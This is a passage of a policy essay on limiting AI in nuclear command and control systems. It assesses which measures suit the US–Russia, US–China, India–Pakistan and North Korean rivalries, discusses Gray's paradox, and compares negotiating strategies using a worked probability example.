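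A perceived lead in AI makes both sides wary of limits. The leader doesn't want to give up its advantage, and the follower suspects that a limit would make its inferiority permanent. Something like this happened in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. It offered to give them up once international controls were working, but the Soviet Union, which was still building its own, wanted the Americans to disarm first, and neither gave way. A perceived lead matters less for measures that prevent accidents, because being ahead in AI doesn't protect a country from its rival's false alarm.

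### The United States and Russia

The United States and Russia have the best communication channels and roughly equal nuclear forces, but they are also indirectly at war. SIPRI recounts that in June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked several Russian air bases and reportedly damaged around a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. A Russian commander watching such an attack has to guess whether Washington helped plan it, and AI-guided drones or a cyber intrusion would make that harder to judge.

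Messages about AI incidents suit the US-Russian relationship well because the two countries' risk reduction centres can already carry them. A renewed promise not to interfere with warning satellites would also suit it. The two countries have had such a rule for most of the time since 1972, and each would know if its own satellite stopped working. However, American satellites help Ukraine, so Moscow might accept the promise only for satellites that watch for missiles.

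The form of a proposal matters here as well as its content. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches. Russia already gives Washington such notice of its strategic missile launches, but its foreign ministry criticised the appeal, as RT reports. Moscow is apparently willing to give notice quietly to one rival, but not at the public request of 41 countries. A treaty on AI in NC3 that requires inspectors is unrealistic while the war lasts. An informal understanding to stay near the old warhead limits is more realistic, and each side can roughly check it from space.

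### The United States and China

China keeps most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so it can't fire most of them within minutes of a warning, but this is changing. Kristensen and Korda think it may have deployed up to 34 warheads and report that it is developing an early-warning system. Once a country has both a warning system and missiles ready to fire, a false alarm becomes much more dangerous. The two governments would do best to agree on launch notices and AI incident messages before China finishes that system, while its officers are still writing their procedures.

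Discussing what human control means in particular cases also fits, since both presidents have accepted the principle, but equal warhead limits and inspections don't. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the three largest powers voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, because China probably wouldn't reach it even if it loaded every launcher. This would avoid the objection about arsenal size, though the Council warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

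A dispute over Taiwan could interrupt any of this. In February 2026 Beijing privately warned that an American arms sale to the island might derail Trump's visit to China, according to a newspaper report cited by Liang. Routine notices between duty officers would be somewhat safer from such disputes than high-level talks, because they don't require a meeting. Washington can also create obstacles. CFR notes that insisting on China's participation in a deal with Russia could act as a "poison pill" for that deal.

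### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have arsenals of similar size and missiles that can reach each other's cities within minutes. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The fighting ended after the two armies' operations chiefs spoke by telephone. If AI helps India find such bases faster, Pakistan has more reason to fear for its weapons in the next conflict, even if India does not intend to destroy them.

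Extending existing agreements to cover cruise missiles, drones and command networks would suit India and Pakistan. The two countries have kept exchanging lists of their nuclear installations after wars and air strikes, which suggests that such routines can continue despite very bad relations.

For India and Pakistan, the most useful safeguard may be storing warheads apart from missiles rather than restricting software. Pakistan is thought to store its warheads this way, and India does so with most of its own. A government that needs hours to prepare a weapon can't fire it right after a two-minute assessment. Submarines will make this separation harder to maintain because they have to carry their warheads to sea. Equal limits on weapons or targeting software don't suit the two countries, since SIPRI finds that India is increasingly developing weapons that can reach all of China. India won't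 give those up to reassure Pakistan.

### North Korea and its opponents

North Korea has about 60 warheads, by SIPRI's estimate, and enough material for at least 30 more. It faces the United States, which has sixty times as many warheads, and South Korea, which openly plans to strike the North's leaders if they use nuclear weapons. North Korean law requires an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. A false report of an attack on the leadership could therefore be as dangerous as a false report of incoming missiles. An officer who fears punishment may also hesitate to tell superiors that the report is wrong.

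Few agreements with North Korea are available. It stopped answering South Korea's routine calls in April 2023, although its officers have at times answered the American-led UN Command at the border while ignoring the South. The United States and South Korea also worry that an arms control agreement would look like acceptance of North Korea's weapons. Limited launch notices are possible, since North Korea has notified Japan before several satellite launches. But Security Council resolutions forbid its ballistic missile launches, and few governments want to create a procedure for announcing them.

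That leaves mostly unilateral steps. The United States and South Korea can require a human decision before any cyber operation that might touch North Korean command networks, and announce large exercises early. They could also talk less about killing North Korea's leaders, though this would weaken deterrence somewhat. Governments can also share useful knowledge with North Korea without an agreement. In December 1962 a Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, publicly described American safeguards against unauthorised launch, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. Governments could similarly publish general advice on keeping warning software separate from launch controls.

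The table gathers these judgements as of early December 2026.

| Measure | United States–Russia | United States–China | India–Pakistan | North Korea and its opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards each state adopts alone | Fit | Fit, especially before China's warning system is ready | Fit, with warheads kept apart from missiles | The main option |
| Messages about AI incidents | Fit, through existing centres | Fit, if military officers staff the channel | Fit, through existing hotlines | Possible through the UN Command |
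| Launch notices | In force | Fit | In force for ballistic missile tests, could cover cruise missiles | Limited to satellite launches |
| No interference with warning or command systems | Fits for warning satellites | Worth seeking, but harder | Fits as an extension of the 1988 ban | One-sided restraint only |
| Shared meaning of human control | Possible among the P5 | Fits, if talks start from cases | Easier with China in the room | Doesn't fit |
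| Limits on weapons | Informal only | Perhaps on launchers | Don't fit without China | Don't fit |
| Inspected limits on AI in NC3 | Don't fit | Don't fit | Don't fit | Don't fit |

### Gray's paradox

The last row fits the argument of British-American strategist Colin Gray in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is available only when it is least needed. In his view, countries that might fight each other need limits but are too hostile to agree on them, while countries that can agree are unlikely to fight, so their agreements achieve little.

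The years after the Cuban missile crisis fit this argument poorly. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline and signed the partial test ban within ten months of nearly going to war. Relations may already have improved by then, but that is a less convincing explanation for later agreements. In May 1972 Richard Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours while Soviet ships were in them, and less than three weeks later he was in Moscow signing the first limits on strategic missiles. In November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe, but by the following July the two governments had agreed to add a fax machine to the hotline.

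Gray was closer to the truth about large reductions. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, observes that neither side gave up essential military capabilities in the early agreements. The reductions came after relations improved in the late 1980s, when both governments had already decided they needed fewer weapons. But his argument also has a logical weakness, since a supporter can dismiss any agreement that rivals do reach as irrelevant, even the one that set up the hotline Johnson used during the 1967 war.

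The lapse of New START only partly supports Gray. Russia suspended the treaty during the worst fighting in Europe for decades, when predictable nuclear forces were especially valuable. But the launch notices continued without a treaty, and the limits also held for a time. Hostility doesn't fully explain the lapse either. SIPRI saw little sign of new negotiations at the end of 2025, despite a partial thaw between Moscow and Washington. American officials wanted a treaty that dealt with China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons, so better relations with Russia alone weren't enough.

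Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser interviewed by CFR, offers a better rule. She thinks arms control becomes possible when rivals see that one part of their competition is bad for all of them. A false alarm is plainly bad for all of them, but AI that finds submarines helps the side that has it. Bad relations therefore rule out fewer AI measures than Gray's paradox implies, though they still rule out most that would require a state to give up a military advantage.

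### Three strategies

One strategy is to begin with easy steps and build on them. It assumes that routine contact makes harder agreements possible and that there is time to wait. The Soviet-American record is encouraging, but progress was slow. The first treaty to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles came 24 years after the hotline. American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998, but those talks haven't led to a nuclear agreement. Easy steps can also prove difficult. A week before the Shenzhen summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three governments were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. The summit's declaration didn't mention AI, although all three had already separately promised some form of human control.

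Another strategy is to seek a binding limit while the technology is young. Its supporters assume that states give up a weapon more readily before they depend on it, and that negotiators can define the weapon in time. The best argument for acting early is the history of missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States was ahead in the late 1960s and left them out of the 1972 limits. The Soviet Union then put them on larger missiles, which threatened American silos, and in 1974 Henry Kissinger said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

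The opportunity to limit AI in NC3 is already shrinking. Kristensen and Korda report the prevailing assumption that AI there mainly does supporting work, such as maintenance and monitoring, rather than targeting or advising leaders in a crisis. Governments might therefore still give up little by limiting those high-risk uses. But a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would probably have to remove tools that officers by then use every day.

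The remaining strategy is to pursue both at once, as Kennedy did in 1963 when he sought a hotline and a ban on all nuclear tests. He got the hotline but only a ban on tests above ground, because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow each year. This strategy assumes that a failure in the ambitious talks won't damage the modest ones, and that a government has enough experts for both. Neither is certain, and the Federation of American Scientists lists funding cuts at the American agencies that would negotiate and carry out an agreement.

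An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. A binding limit has a 10 per cent chance if negotiators try now. After five years of easy steps the chance would be 20 per cent, but only if militaries haven't yet become dependent on the technology. Let q be the probability that they haven't. Waiting gives the better chance of a treaty only if

0.20 × q > 0.10, so q > 50 per cent.

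If q is 40 per cent, waiting gives an 8 per cent chance and trying only now gives 10 per cent. Taking the easy steps while trying now, and trying again in five years if necessary, gives

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.20 × 0.40) = 17.2 per cent.

Even if the first failure halved the later chance of success, the total would be 13.6 per cent. The combined strategy also provides the hotlines and notices in the meantime. It would lose this advantage if a government refused to sign a launch notification agreement until its rival accepted the treaty, so negotiators should keep the two sets of talks separate.

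### A thaw, an accident and a breakthrough

A thaw between Washington and Moscow, perhaps after a ceasefire in Ukraine, would help the binding limit most. Governments might consider inspections again, and the chance of a treaty could move closer to 32 per cent, the point at which the treaty overtook the safety review in the earlier worked comparison. But thaws can be short. Kennedy died within four months of the test ban's signing, and Khrushchev lost power the next year. Governments that had already agreed on hotlines and notices could use a thaw to work on harder questions, if their officials had a draft ready. India and Pakistan would gain little from such a thaw, and North Korea's opponents might gain nothing.

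A serious AI-related incident could push governments towards agreement or away from it. The Cuban missile crisis was public, frightened both sides and led to agreements within a year. The false alarm that Petrov handled became known only in the 1990s, so it put no pressure on anyone at the time. If both governments recognised an incident as an accident, they would be more likely to agree to incident reporting at once and perhaps to a binding limit soon afterwards. If one side regarded an intrusion as deliberate, it would probably end the talks and encourage the hasty adoption of AI (route 5). The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic came two months before the United States and China announced their reporting channel, but the two governments had agreed to start talks in May, so the incidents can't fully explain it.

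A breakthrough that exposed submarines would be much worse for all three strategies. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and the United States keeps roughly half of its deployed warheads on them, while Russia and China could rely more on mobile land-based missiles. The exposed states would want more weapons, faster warning and perhaps a launch-on-warning policy, which would make software errors more dangerous. Confidence-building measures would still help prevent false alarms but wouldn't make submarines harder to find. A ban on the tracking software would come too late, and nobody could verify it.

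Rivals could instead agree on areas of sea where neither hunts the other's submarines. Analysts proposed this during the Cold War, but no government adopted it. Each side could at least see ships and aircraft entering such an area. If the breakthrough came from satellites, the zones wouldn't help, and the exposed states would need decoys, more submarines or mobile missiles on land. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues didn't think easier detection would change the risk of nuclear catastrophe. If they are wrong, the states that depend most on submarines will need those alternatives before the breakthrough, because a new submarine takes years to build.
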